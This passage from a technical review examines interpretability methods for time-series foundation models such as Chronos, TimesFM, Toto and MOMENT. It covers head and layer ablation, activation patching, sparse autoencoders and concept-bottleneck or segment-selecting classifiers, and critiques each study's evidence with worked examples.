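which is the average score of the abnormal beats. If the classifier reads the edited hidden states directly, most beats should therefore switch class whatever MOMENT normally does with that direction. Adding random vectors of the same length would have shown whether the direction mattered, and a cardiologist could have judged whether the reconstructed beats looked like a known disorder.

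Some researchers draw broader conclusions from such edits. *time2time* (2025), which edits hidden states to simulate rare market events, describes its results as causal evidence that the models encode "abstract, steerable market regime concepts". Such an edit can show that a model can be steered with a concept, but not whether the model uses that concept in ordinary forecasts.

### Removing heads and layers from five forecasters

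Ablation removes part of what the network already computes. Each layer of a Transformer adds two kinds of output to the hidden states, one from its attention *heads*, which are separate attention calculations running side by side, and one from a small feed-forward network, or MLP. Bao, Vattikuti and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Redundancies in Time Series Foundation Models*, set these outputs to zero in Chronos, Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM-2.5, Toto and Moirai.

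All five models could lose an entire middle layer with little effect on their forecasts, whereas the first and last layers were usually essential. In TimesFM-2.5, removing all 16 heads from one middle layer hardly changed the error on most of GIFT-Eval's 97 tasks. Removing all the heads from the first layer raised the error by at least 25% on almost every task.

To choose which heads to remove within a layer, the researchers used the *stable rank* of the matrix that a head uses to compare time steps:

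stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

The singular values σ measure the strength of the separate patterns that the head compares, with σ₁ the strongest. Values of 3, 1 and 1 give a stable rank of 1.2, and three equal values give 3. A high stable rank may indicate a head that averages broadly over the past. In several of the layers that could best spare heads, removing the heads with a high stable rank first did the least damage, but not in every layer. For each layer, the researchers found the smallest number of heads needed to keep the error within 1% of the original.

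The table shows what happened when they thinned several layers at once.

| Model | Parts removed | Scaled error | CRPS | Tasks with scaled error up 5% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-2.5 | 28% of heads, 2 MLPs | +6.1% | +5.9% | 52 of 97 |
| Toto | 29% of heads | +3.5% | +3.6% | 26 of 97 |
| Toto | 43% of heads | +10.1% | +10.0% | 57 of 97 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 28% of heads, 6 MLPs | +4.2% | +0.2% | 38 of 97 |
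| Chronos-Bolt | 42% of heads, 6 MLPs | +10.7% | +6.4% | 57 of 97 |

Removing the parts that Bao and colleagues call redundant raises CRPS by 5.9%, which is more than the gap between the first and fifth models in The Forecasting Company's comparison. In the published examples, the forecasts keep their daily and weekly cycles, whereas removing the same number of randomly chosen heads can destroy them. The researchers chose the layers, and how much to remove from them, using results from the same benchmark, so CRPS could rise more on new data.

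If a head's output is never close to zero in normal use, setting it to zero gives the rest of the model an off-distribution input, so the resulting damage may overstate the head's importance. Replacing the output with its average over many series would be a gentler test.

Chronos provides the clearest link between a component and a recognisable behaviour. Forecasting models often copy a stretch of their context, which Bao and colleagues call *context parroting*. Some of Chronos's attention heads are *sharp*, meaning that at each forecast step they put nearly all their attention on one past moment. That moment moves forward with the forecast, as it would if the model were copying. Other heads are *diffuse* and spread their attention widely.

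Removing 32% of the heads, starting with the most diffuse, left the copying intact. In some examples, though, removing a single sharp head made the forecast lose its structure. In a solar power example where Chronos had forecast a constant average, removing a single sharp head changed little. The evidence consists of selected charts, so it is unclear how often a forecast depends on one head. The grid engineer could still use this kind of finding, because it bears on whether tomorrow's predicted peak is a copy of an earlier one.

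Language models also have copying heads called *induction heads*, which find an earlier occurrence of the current item and copy what followed it. Bao and colleagues tested for them in Chronos using random sequences repeated four times. Of the 144 heads, 12 qualified as induction heads, 10 were sharp, and two were both. An overlap of two or more would occur by chance about one time in five, so this standard test from language research doesn't reliably find the heads that copy in Chronos.

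The researchers also examined what Chronos would forecast if it stopped after each layer. Forecasts from the early layers included several possible paths, some of which did not connect to the end of the context. The middle layers did not consistently improve the forecasts, which narrowed to one path at the last layer. These intermediate forecasts may be misleading, because Chronos's output layer was trained only on the final hidden states.

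### Tracing one decision through a small classifier

Activation patching can trace a decision in more detail. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-based Time Series Classification* (Kalnāre, Kitharidis and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a network with three layers of eight attention heads each. The network uses 12 measurements at each of 25 time steps to identify which of nine speakers pronounced a Japanese vowel, and it is right 97.6% of the time.

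They chose two recordings of the same speaker. The network identified the speaker with near certainty in one, but in the other it gave the right speaker a probability of only 10.7%. They ran the first recording, stored the outputs of the heads, and inserted some of these outputs while the network processed the second. The score was the change in the probability of the right speaker:

ΔP = P(after patching) − P(before)

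Patching all eight heads in the first layer almost completely corrected the mistake, with a ΔP of 0.89. Patching later layers had smaller effects. Within the first layer, patching any one of five heads alone raised the probability to about 78%. Head 6 had the largest individual effect, with a ΔP of 0.68.

The researchers then patched head 6 at one time step at a time. Four steps, at positions 1, 16, 21 and 23, each raised the probability by more than 0.05, and about half had almost no effect. The 25 separate effects add up to 0.43, well below the 0.68 for the whole head, so the time steps reinforced one another. The five heads, by contrast, could substitute for one another, since their separate effects add up to more than 3 and a probability can't rise by more than 1.

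Combining the strongest patches from all layers gave similarly uneven results. Each patch replaced one head's output at one time step. The five strongest together raised the probability to 54%, adding the sixth lowered it to 48%, and the top ten together raised it to 74%.

Patching the first layer again had the largest effect in a second pair of recordings, from another speaker. But the most influential head was now head 3, with a ΔP of only 0.19. The heads that matter differ between examples, so a diagram of one decision doesn't describe the whole network. The first layer's large effect is also partly a result of the method, because all the later layers work on the patched values. Replacing the entire input would correct the mistake completely without showing which part of the network caused it.

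### Why large forecasters are harder to trace

The small classifier has 24 heads and 25 time steps, so there are 600 places to patch. TimesFM-2.5 has 320 heads, and the engineer's 2,016 readings fill 63 input patches, which makes 20,160 places. Trying each one is feasible, since it would take about 47 minutes if a run took 140 milliseconds, as Mistral reported for Timestral. But the vowel example shows that combinations matter, and there are more than 200 million pairs.

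The result is also harder to score, because Chronos-2 outputs 21 quantiles for each of 96 future steps, whereas the classifier outputs one probability for the right speaker. One patch might raise the evening peak, widen the forecast band and delay the fall after the peak, and the investigator has to decide which of these changes to score.

Kalnāre and colleagues add that the method takes a lot of manual work. Their two vowel recordings differ in many ways, so a successful patch shows that a head carried useful information but not what that information was. The donor exchange in Toto had the same weakness. Matched artificial histories could help. If two of them differ only in slope, any effect of patching a head between them must come from the slope.

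Patching is easier to interpret when the designer has assigned a component a meaning in advance. *Enforcing Interpretability using Concept Bottleneck Transformer Layers* describes a forecaster with one component reserved for the time of day and similar information. The researchers fed the model shifted time stamps, restored only that component's original values, and took the result as evidence that the component represents time. In a general-purpose forecaster, researchers would first have to find such a component.

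### What redundancy means for an explanation

If a model works almost as well without a third of its heads, researchers could study the smaller version, which has fewer parts to explain. Yu and colleagues compressed a version of Chronos so that it used 81.4% less memory and ran in 65.4% less time, with no loss of accuracy. They also found that early layers are often easier to compress than later ones. Bao and colleagues found that the first layer is essential, but both findings can be true because a layer can do a simple job that no other part of the model does. However, an explanation of a compressed model applies to the original only to the extent that the two compute their forecasts in the same way.

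Redundancy also makes single removals misleading. Like Monday's and Tuesday's readings in the Shapley example, two heads that both pass on the daily cycle can each look unimportant when removed alone. Wiliński and colleagues' results for Chronos-Large on Australian electricity demand show how large this effect can be:

| Blocks thinned | Change in scaled error |
|---|---|
| Block 1 | −0.010 |
| Block 2 | −0.055 |
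| Block 3 | +0.018 |
| Block 4 | +0.211 |
| All four together | +1.166 |

Thinning the four blocks separately produces changes that add up to 0.164, about a seventh of the damage from thinning all four together. The first three blocks look dispensable when judged one at a time.

Other parts do behave as if they were independent. Bao and colleagues thinned four of Toto's layers, each by an amount that reduces performance by at most 1% on its own, and the combined reduction was 3.5%. Researchers therefore can't assume that parts interact or that they are independent, and have to test them in groups. The remaining parts may also change their behavior after a removal. Bao and colleagues cite work on language models in which later heads contributed more after earlier ones were removed.

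*Less Is More*, a study of pruning, suggests that parts may also look redundant because a model uses different parts of its network for different forecasting tasks. A part that only a few kinds of series need would hardly affect an average over many datasets. The Chronos-Large results fit this explanation. Thinning all four blocks lowered the error on three collections of yearly series from forecasting competitions but doubled it on electricity load in Texas, from 0.627 to 1.281. Testing only the yearly series would have missed this increase.

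## Sparse autoencoders: searching for features without labels

A network's designers choose its heads and layers, but none of these parts has to do a single recognisable job. Probes can look only for properties that somebody has thought to label. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few features. It learns these features from the hidden states alone, without labels, and researchers then work out what each one responds to. In principle, the method could find a pattern that no forecaster has named. Researchers have tried it on language models and on models of images, proteins and sound.

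### More features than dimensions

The usual reason for learning a large dictionary is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network can represent more features than there are numbers in its hidden state by giving the features overlapping directions. Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, and the network must track a daily cycle, a jump and a noisy stretch. It could use the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. A jump of strength 2 then gives the hidden state (−1, 1.73), whose dot products with the three directions are −1, 2 and −1. If the network sets negative values to zero, only the jump remains, with its exact strength of 2.

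If a cycle and a jump both occur with strength 2, the hidden state is (1, 1.73), and each reads as 1, half its true strength. If all three features occur with equal strength, they cancel out and the hidden state is (0, 0). Superposition therefore works only when few features are active at once. It also makes individual numbers in the hidden state hard to interpret, because the first number here depends on all three features. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) calls such units polysemantic.

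A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the separate directions. The common TopK version computes

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc, k)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the hidden state, z holds one value for each feature, and TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. The columns of W_dec are the directions in the dictionary. Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b to bring the reconstruction x̂ as close as possible to x.

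In the two-number example, suppose k = 1, the constants are zero, and the autoencoder has learned the three directions correctly. For the hidden state (0.9, 0.1), the feature values before TopK are 0.9 for the cycle, −0.36 for the jump and −0.54 for noise. TopK keeps only the first, so the reconstruction is (0.9, 0). It loses the remaining (0, 0.1), which the forecast could depend on.

### What the features of Chronos respond to

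Mishra trained six TopK autoencoders on the first Chronos, each with 8,192 features and k = 64. Three use hidden states from the encoder, after blocks 5, 11 and 23 (the final block). Two use hidden states from the decoder, and one uses the output of the attention that passes information from the encoder to the decoder. Only 64 features are active per reading, but a full context of 512 readings still produces 32,768 active values at each encoder layer, which is too many for a person to read.

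Only 17.2% of the features tracked a known property well enough to get a label, and the share varies widely between layers:

| Encoder block | Features active | Features labeled | Most common labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.8% | 4.9% | High frequency (97), high volatility (68) |
| 11 | 23.3% | 25.8% | Upward jump (1,024), noise (413) |
| 23 | 54.0% | 59.8% | Seasonality (1,439), upward jump (1,097) |

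Mishra interprets the rising share of labeled features as a hierarchy, in which early layers detect simple local patterns and the final encoder layer holds a rich set of concepts. But the share of labeled features closely follows the share of active ones, though it is slightly higher, presumably because the two counts come from different data. At block 5, about 95% of the dictionary was inactive, and an inactive feature can't correlate with anything. The rise may therefore mainly reflect how much of its dictionary each autoencoder used. The close match also suggests that many of the unlabeled features in these layers are unused, rather than patterns that lack a name.

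The mix of labels does change in a way that activity can't explain. Seasonality accounts for about 2% of the labeled features at block 11 and 29% at block 23. Mishra describes block 11 as a hub for detecting change because upward jumps are its most common label. But block 11 has 1,024 features labeled as upward jumps and fewer than ten labeled as downward jumps, and a layer that detected change in general should have plenty of both. Perhaps some of these upward-jump features simply respond to high values, which are common after an upward jump.

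### Does every feature matter to the forecast?

Mishra then tested whether Chronos uses the features. He set features to zero one at a time, replaced the original hidden state with the resulting reconstruction, and measured the change in CRPS on electricity transformer data. All 392 removals made the forecast worse, and he concluded that every tested feature carries information the model uses. He also removed features cumulatively.

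| Encoder block | Features tested | Median rise in CRPS, one removed | Largest rise | Standard deviation | CRPS as more are removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64 | 0.95 | 26.32 | 5.12 | 7.05 → 21.54 |
| 11 | 64 | 1.26 | 38.61 | 6.95 | 2.61 → 25.32 |
| 23 | 64 | 2.98 | 11.65 | 2.07 | 3.62 → 2.73 |
| 23, larger run | 200 | 2.37 | 2.44 | 0.03 | 3.59 → 3.58 |

The meaning of these rises depends on the starting point. Mishra subtracts the "original" CRPS without saying whether it comes from the unmodified Chronos or from Chronos running on the complete reconstruction. If it comes from the unmodified model, each rise has two parts:

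CRPS(one removed) − CRPS(unmodified) = [CRPS(one removed) − CRPS(reconstruction)] + [CRPS(reconstruction) − CRPS(unmodified)]

Only the first bracket measures the feature's effect. The second measures the damage from the autoencoder's own errors, which is the same for every feature.

In the two-number example, suppose the output layer computes the forecast as the first number plus five times the second. The hidden state (0.9, 0.1) gives a forecast of 1.4, and its reconstruction (0.9, 0) gives 0.9. Removing the jump feature leaves the forecast at 0.9, because the feature was already zero. Comparing that forecast with the unmodified model's would wrongly attribute the 0.5 difference to the feature, when it comes from the reconstruction error.

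The larger run at block 23 looks very much like this. Removing each of 200 features individually raised CRPS by 2.37 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.03, so it hardly mattered which feature was missing. When the features were removed cumulatively, CRPS started at 3.59 and was 3.58 once all 200 were gone. If each feature really accounted for 2.37, CRPS should have risen substantially. The starting score apparently already reflects one removed feature, which would put the unmodified model's CRPS at about 3.59 − 2.37 = 1.2. In that case, the autoencoder's reconstruction alone roughly triples the error.

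A constant penalty would also explain why all 392 results are positive. The forecasts came from only four or eight sampled paths, so chance should have made some results negative for features with little effect. A constant penalty would also fit better with what Bao and colleagues found, that Chronos can lose a whole middle layer with little harm. Skipping a layer leaves the earlier layers' output intact, whereas the autoencoder rewrites the entire hidden state. Mishra does not report the score for a reconstruction with nothing removed. Measuring it would take one extra run and would settle the matter.

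The apparent improvement at the final encoder layer has the same problem. Removing 64 features there lowered CRPS from 3.62 to 2.73, and Mishra suggests that these features help with other kinds of data but worsen forecasts on this kind. But if the unmodified model scores about 1.2, the removals only reversed part of the error that the autoencoder had added. The larger run, with four times as many series and twice as many sampled paths, showed no improvement.

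A constant can't explain the differences between features at blocks 5 and 11. At block 11, removing feature 4616 raised CRPS by 38.61, compared with a median of 1.26, so the forecast is clearly sensitive to that direction. But removing 64 features together, apparently including this one, gave a CRPS of only 25.32. Removing the other 63 therefore reduced the error, which suggests that part of the increase from removing feature 4616 alone came from creating an unnatural hidden state.

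Mishra also concludes that Chronos relies more on detecting abrupt changes than on recognising periodic patterns. This conclusion combines two separate facts about block 11, that many of its features are labelled "upward jump" and that some of its features matter a lot. He gives no label for feature 4616, so the features that matter may not be the ones that respond to jumps.

### Dictionaries designed for signals

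In *TSAE*, Liu and Xie (2026) measured the effect of removing features by comparing the resulting forecast with the one from the complete reconstruction, which cancels the autoencoder's own error. They studied PatchTST, a small patch-based forecaster, trained separately on three sets of electricity transformer data. They chose features whose activity tracked a simple property of the signal, such as its steepness, and paired each with a control that was active about as often but tracked the property less well. Removing the chosen features changed the forecast 2.04, 2.05 and 2.40 times as much as removing the controls on the three datasets.

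These features belong to a dictionary shared by all variables. For features reserved for a single variable, the ratios were 2.97, 1.06 and 1.30. This is better evidence than Mishra's that a forecast can depend on features people can describe, but the test used only 12 series for each feature. It also matched pairs by how often the features were active, not how strongly, so the chosen features may simply have been more strongly active.

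Their autoencoder also differs from the standard design. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Priors in time*, showed that standard sparse autoencoders treat concepts at different moments as independent. That is a poor assumption for signals, since a trend in one patch usually continues into the next. Liu and Xie therefore add a penalty when features change between neighbouring patches p and p + 1:

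w · |zₚ₊₁ − zₚ|₁, with w = exp(−d²/2)

where d is the distance between the two patches of the raw signal. For identical patches, w is 1 and any change in the features costs the full amount. At a distance of 2, w is only 0.14, so the features can change when the signal does. On one dataset, neighbouring patches shared about 10 of their 24 strongest features, compared with about 7 for a standard autoencoder.

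Liu and Xie's autoencoder reproduced PatchTST's hidden states more accurately than four other types, but this accuracy didn't make its features easier to name. On the ETTh2 dataset, the features that best tracked simple signal properties came from the type with the largest reconstruction error, with a correlation of 0.75 compared with 0.57 for Liu and Xie's. All five types also activated roughly 200 to 300 features per patch, far too many for a reader to follow.

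Hospital data has many more variables, so a feature needs to specify which measurements it involves and when. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) built a dictionary of 1,280 entries, each with a short list of variables and up to four time windows within a 48-hour stay in intensive care. A language model wrote the labels, and four clinicians gave the entries average plausibility ratings between 4.07 and 4.40.

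Some of that plausibility comes from the training objective, which includes a term that pushes each entry towards variables from a single body system, such as the heart or the kidneys. These entries will look sensible to a doctor even if the model being explained combines body systems differently. Yeo and colleagues tested faithfulness separately by removing the measurements that their method ranked highest. For four of the five models, this changed the predictions more than removing those ranked highest by any competing method.

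### Chronos-2 and MOMENT

Felix Divo and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Chronos-2, a much newer model than the one Mishra studied. *Finding the Zeitgeist in Time Series Foundation Models* describes the method as workable and scalable on this model, and the work as a first step. It found features that match coherent temporal patterns, which is encouraging, but that alone doesn't show that the forecast depends on those features.

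Two unrelated papers from 2026 use the name TimeSAE. The first, *TimeSAE*, from a workshop at the machine learning conference ICLR, applies sparse autoencoders to the hidden states of the large version of MOMENT. It reports a reconstruction R² of 0.79 with 99.9% of the feature values at zero. In Mishra's setting, where 64 of 8,192 features are active, 99.2% are zero.

An R² of 0.79 means the reconstruction misses 21% of the variation in the hidden states. How much this matters depends on which part is missing. Yang and colleagues estimated that most of the change in hidden states caused by changing a signal property has no direct effect on the forecast, so the missing 21% could contain nothing that affects the forecast or nearly everything that does. Comparing forecasts made from the original and reconstructed hidden states would show how much the missing part matters better than R² does.

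The workshop paper also steered MOMENT by changing individual features, and describes them as "orthogonal control knobs" that shift the forecast predictably and linearly. Linearity is weak evidence if the changes were small. For any smooth network f, adding a small amount λ of a direction d to the hidden state h gives

f(h + λd) ≈ f(h) + λJd

where J is the matrix of the forecast's sensitivities to the hidden state. The shift is therefore nearly proportional to λ for every direction, including a random one. The result would be more informative if the shifts stayed linear over the full range of values the feature takes in real data, and if random directions of the same length did not behave the same way.

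### Concepts learned from inputs and outputs alone

The other method called TimeSAE (Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues, ICML 2026) analyzes a forecaster f without examining its internals. An encoder turns the input series x into a sparse list of concepts, and a decoder rebuilds a series x̃ from them. Training pushes x̃ to match x and the forecast f(x̃) to match f(x). To measure how much a concept matters, the researcher changes it, decodes the altered list into a new series, and runs the forecaster on that series.

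The method addresses the off-distribution problem by producing altered series that should look more realistic than ones with zeros pasted in. It also works on models available only through an online service, such as TimeGPT, which Oublal and colleagues tested.

The concepts describe how the forecaster behaves and need not correspond to anything inside it. A forecaster that merely copies the last 24 hours would get credit for a "trend" concept, as with the trend scores that Kechris and colleagues computed for TimesFM.

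Oublal and colleagues prove that their method ranks concepts in the right order. The true effect of an intervention is the average change in the output if somebody could alter exactly that concept in the world and nothing else. The estimated effect uses the decoder's altered series instead. The theorem assumes that the output for the altered series differs from the output under the exact intervention by at most ε_cf on average. Rebuilding the original series adds an error ε_rec. If one intervention's true effect is larger than another's by Δ, then

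estimated gap ≥ Δ − 2(ε_cf + ε_rec)

so the order is right whenever the total error is less than Δ/2. For example, suppose two concepts truly raise the forecast by 0.5 and 0.3 gigawatts. With errors of at most 0.09, the estimates are at worst 0.41 and 0.39, which is still the right order. With errors of 0.12, they could be 0.38 and 0.42.

The proof is correct, but its conclusion follows almost entirely from the assumption that the estimation errors are small. Any method with accurate enough estimates will rank effects correctly, whether or not it uses a sparse autoencoder. The theorem gives no reason to expect small errors, so evidence for them has to come from experiments.

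The main check used artificial series with known causes. The estimated effects of 200 interventions had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the true effects, so the ranking is mostly right. The paper reports that the average error satisfies the theorem's condition, but the condition can't hold for every pair, because the rank correlation would then be exactly 1. For real demand data, nobody knows the true effects, so a user can't check which pairs of concepts are far enough apart to trust their ranking.

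Their faithfulness score also has the flaw that probably affects Mishra's results. It compares the forecaster's output on the original series with its output on a rebuilt series that lacks the relevant concepts, so rebuilding errors raise the score. These errors probably aren't the main reason for the method's high scores, though. Removing the training term that keeps f(x̃) close to f(x) should make rebuilding less accurate, which would raise the score if these errors were the main cause, but the score fell from 2.12 to 1.31.

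### Does forecasting need superposition?

Yıldırım used sparse autoencoders to test whether a forecaster needs superposition, which means packing many features into fewer dimensions. If the network does this, a larger dictionary should recover more features, and forecasts made from the reconstruction should get closer to the network's original forecasts. Yıldırım trained a separate one-layer PatchTST on each of eight datasets, then learned dictionaries with 0.5, 1 and 4 times as many features as the layer's feed-forward part has dimensions.

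The largest dictionary is eight times the size of the smallest, but the forecasting error differed by only 0.214% on average. For 96-step forecasts on ETTh2, the largest dictionary cut the reconstruction error from 0.0165 to 0.0085, but the extra detail it captured barely changed the forecasting error. Multiplying the ten most active features by five, one at a time, shifted the forecasts by 0.031 on average. On ETTh1, the shift was about 5% of the model's typical error.

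This experiment reports the error with the reconstruction in place and nothing removed, a baseline missing from *Dissecting Chronos*. In most cases, the reconstruction changed the error by less than 1%, and the largest increase was 3.3%. Accurate reconstruction is evidently possible in a small network, though Yıldırım replaced only part of one layer's computation, while Mishra replaced the whole hidden state.

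The extra features did help with 336-step traffic forecasts, where the smallest dictionary raised the error by 2.99% and the largest by only 1.23%. Traffic also had the most unused features, over 60% at the longer horizons, compared with less than 8% for every other dataset.

The result is weak evidence about foundation models, because superposition should appear only when a network has more features to represent than dimensions. A network trained on hourly readings from one electrical transformer may need to represent little more than a level, a slope and a daily cycle, and even Yıldırım's narrowest networks have 32 dimensions in the part he studied. A model used across many fields probably has far more features to represent.

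Mishra's results don't show superposition in foundation models either. The final encoder layer had about 4,400 active features for hidden states of 1,024 numbers, but an autoencoder with a large dictionary can split one property, such as slope, among many features that each cover a different range of values. Running Yıldırım's test on Chronos-2 with dictionaries of several sizes, and measuring the forecast each time, would be more informative.

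### Features from networks that learned nothing

A sparse autoencoder can produce features that look meaningful even when the network has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to about 7 billion parameters, then repeated this after replacing all the models' weights with random numbers. For 100 features per autoencoder, a separate language model wrote an explanation of each feature and used it to judge which of the marked words activated that feature.

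In many settings, especially with the larger models, explanations of features from the random networks scored about as well as explanations of features from trained ones. Scores fell to near chance only when the researchers gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared. Much of the structure apparently comes from the text itself, and a random network preserves it.

The features differed, though. Most features in the random networks responded to one word or a handful of words at every depth, while those in later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues also cite two cases in which the scores or features clearly differed between trained and random networks, one with single-layer language models and one with models of chess.

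The same could easily happen with signals. Random networks separate patches by frequency, and untrained copies of time-series models classify series almost as well as trained ones. An autoencoder on an untrained Chronos might also produce thousands of features that correlate with seasonality or upward jumps. Mishra didn't run this control, so we can't tell from his label counts what Chronos learned. Another check would be to shuffle the earlier readings and see whether a feature's activity changes. If it doesn't, the feature responds to the current value and not to a pattern over time.

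Even on a trained network, the same method can produce many different dictionaries. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. In one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared in both dictionaries. TopK autoencoders, the type Mishra used, depended more on the starting weights than an older type did. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the features as a useful way to divide up the hidden states rather than as a complete list of what the model uses. Feature 4616 of Chronos might not appear in a second run. Retraining the autoencoder a few times would show whether a feature with the same effect appears each time.

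## Models built to be readable, and models that describe signals in words

Some researchers build forecasters and classifiers whose parts have known meanings from the start, so nobody has to search the network for features afterward. Others train language models to describe signals in words. These designs can be less accurate, and the readable part may have too little influence on the output to explain it.

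### A forecaster with components reserved for concepts

A *concept bottleneck model* first predicts a set of named concepts and then computes its answer from those concepts alone. Training one normally requires data with every concept labeled, and few time series have such labels. *Enforcing Interpretability in Time Series Transformers* (van Sprang, Acar and Zuidema, 2024) avoids the labeling by using concepts that a computer can supply. It takes the Autoformer, a forecasting Transformer that handles trend and season separately, and divides the output of one encoder layer into three components. One is trained to resemble the forecasts of a simple autoregression fitted to the same data, and another to resemble the hour of the day. The third is unconstrained.

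They measured resemblance with CKA, the 0-to-1 similarity score that Wiliński and colleagues used to compare layers. Training then minimised

(1 − α) · MSE + α · (1 − C)

where MSE is the forecast error, C is the average CKA between the two components and their concepts, and α was 0.3 in the main experiments. Transformers normally also carry each layer's input past the layer unchanged, so the researchers removed this shortcut around the bottleneck.

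They built one version with the components in the feed-forward network and one with the components in the attention heads. The table gives mean squared errors.

| Dataset | No bottleneck | Feed-forward version | Attention version | Autoregression alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.280 | 0.207 | 0.231 | 0.497 |
| Traffic | 0.619 | 0.393 | 0.642 | 0.420 |
| Weather | 0.269 | 0.271 | 0.290 | 0.006 |
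| Illness | 3.405 | 3.661 | 3.586 | 1.027 |
| Exchange rates | 0.152 | 0.155 | 0.195 | 0.082 |
| Electricity transformers | 0.155 | 0.174 | 0.177 | 0.034 |

Two entries that favour the bottleneck are doubtful. The 0.280 for electricity is an average of five runs with a standard deviation of 0.165, so one run probably failed. A very similar network without a bottleneck scored 0.202. The 0.393 for traffic and its standard deviation both match those reported for the attention version's mean absolute error, which suggests a copying mistake. A feed-forward version without the free component scored 0.627. On the other four datasets, the feed-forward bottleneck raised the error by 1% to 12% and the attention bottleneck by 5% to 28%.

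The autoregression alone had the lowest error on four of the six datasets, which the researchers take as a sign that the series contain many linear relationships. If so, a user could skip the Transformer and read the autoregression's weights. But on the weather dataset, the Transformer's error is about 45 times the autoregression's. Such a large gap suggests that the two figures may not cover the same variables or horizon.

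Information can reach the forecast without passing through the readable concepts. Some of it passes through the free component. When van Sprang and colleagues decoded each component separately, this one supplied rapid detail, such as a small second peak in electricity use. The trend also avoids the concepts, because the Autoformer assembles it in the decoder and the bottleneck is in the encoder.

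The third route is concept leakage, where the named components carry information beyond their concepts. On electricity data, the CKA between the autoregression and its feed-forward component was only 0.61. Suppose the component is the sum of the autoregression's forecast, with variance 1, and an unrelated signal with variance v. Then CKA = 1/√(1 + v²), which is 0.61 when v is 1.3. The component could therefore contain more variation from the unrelated signal than from the forecast. Removing the free component barely changed the errors on most datasets, so either the two concepts are nearly sufficient for forecasting or their components also carry the other information the model needs.

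The researchers also ran the time-shift test described earlier, with time stamps that were wrong by up to 23 hours. In the feed-forward version, restoring the hour-of-day component brought the error close to its original level for every shift. In the attention version, the same correction made the forecasts worse for small shifts. Yet the attention component had the higher CKA with the hour of the day (0.99 compared with 0.77), so a close match to a concept evidently doesn't guarantee that a component is a good place to correct the forecast.

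A foundation model would need different concepts. Chronos-2 often doesn't receive the hour of the day, and an autoregression fitted to electricity use isn't useful for interpreting heartbeats.

### Classifiers that see only selected segments

Lee, Lee and Lee (2026), in *INSHAPE*, limit what a classifier can see. Their software cuts a series at the points where its behaviour changes. A small network, the selector, then chooses which segments to keep, and the software replaces the rest with zeros. Only the result reaches the predictor, a standard black-box classifier called InceptionTime. Training adjusts both networks together to minimise

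L(y, h(x ⊙ g)) + λ|g|

where x is the series, g is the mask, h is the predictor, L is its classification loss for the true class y, and |g| counts the readings kept. Each series gets its own shapelets, which are continuous and never overlap, so they are easier to look at than a saliency map of scattered points.

INSHAPE kept an average of 2.4 segments per series on the UCR archive, a standard collection of 128 datasets. Lee and colleagues compared its accuracy with that of SoftShape and InterpGN, two earlier methods that combine a readable part with a network that receives the whole series.

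| Method | Complete model | Readable part only |
|---|---|---|
| SoftShape | 84.00% | 78.20% |
| InterpGN | 79.88% | 73.75% |
| INSHAPE | – | 84.05% |

Restricting the earlier methods to their readable parts lowered each one's score by about six points. INSHAPE matches the better of the complete models without relying on unreadable parts. The results don't include InceptionTime on whole series, which would directly show how much performance INSHAPE loses by being readable. INSHAPE's segments also cover 49% of each series on average, so the reader still has to interpret about half the curve.

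The segments show which parts of a series the classifier used, but not what rule it applied to them. In one artificial test, each series contained an upward and a downward peak, and the class depended only on which came first. Earlier shapelet methods did little better than guessing when their shapelets were only one peak long. INSHAPE picked out both peaks and did better, but those two peaks are the correct segments to highlight in both classes. The rule about their order is inside InceptionTime, so the reader has to guess it.

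The pattern of zeros could also carry information. If the selector kept the first half of every abnormal series and the second half of every normal one, the predictor could tell the classes apart from the position of the zeros alone. The selector evaluates each segment separately, which makes such a code harder to learn but doesn't rule it out. Training a classifier only on the pattern of kept and dropped readings would show whether the code exists.

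Lee and colleagues grouped the segments selected from heartbeats in the ECG5000 dataset into typical shapes and found that these lay within or near the QRS complex, the main spike of each beat. This is better evidence about the classifier than a similar match for ShapeX, because INSHAPE's predictor receives only the selected segments. But the evidence consists of charts without an overlap score, and segments that covered half of each beat would often touch the QRS complex by chance. The QRS complex is also the wrong place to look for some classes. Supraventricular premature beats, one of the dataset's five classes, usually have a normal QRS complex and stand out because they come early.

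The typical shapes could serve as a shared vocabulary for a whole dataset, but replacing each selected segment with the nearest typical shape lowered accuracy from 86.8% to 81.5% across 18 datasets.

### Explicit models fitted by agents

Some forecasters would rather go back to formulas. In March 2026, a blogger who has built forecasts at the Federal Reserve, Amazon and Stripe, shako (2026), in *Against Time Series Foundation Models*, predicted that general AI agents would study each forecasting problem and then fit "something closer to a structural time-series model". Such a model adds up named parts:

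load = trend + daily cycle + holiday effect + noise

An engineer could see which part had changed since last month and defend the forecast to whoever pays for the reserve capacity.

The main argument against foundation models is that their gains are modest. shako reports that the best models on fev-bench improve by 35–40% on a forecast that repeats the last season, and concludes that the benchmark series contain little structure for a large network to learn. Benchmark builders also tend to choose well-behaved series, which makes patterns look more universal than they are.

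Even a gain of this size can be close to the maximum. Suppose a series has a fixed daily cycle plus independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The ideal forecast's only error is the noise in the new reading. If the forecast instead repeats the value from the same time yesterday, its error is the difference between two noise terms, which has a standard deviation of √2σ. The ideal forecast's mean absolute error is therefore only 29% lower. This supports the view that little is left to gain on such series, but the limit also applies to an agent's structural model.

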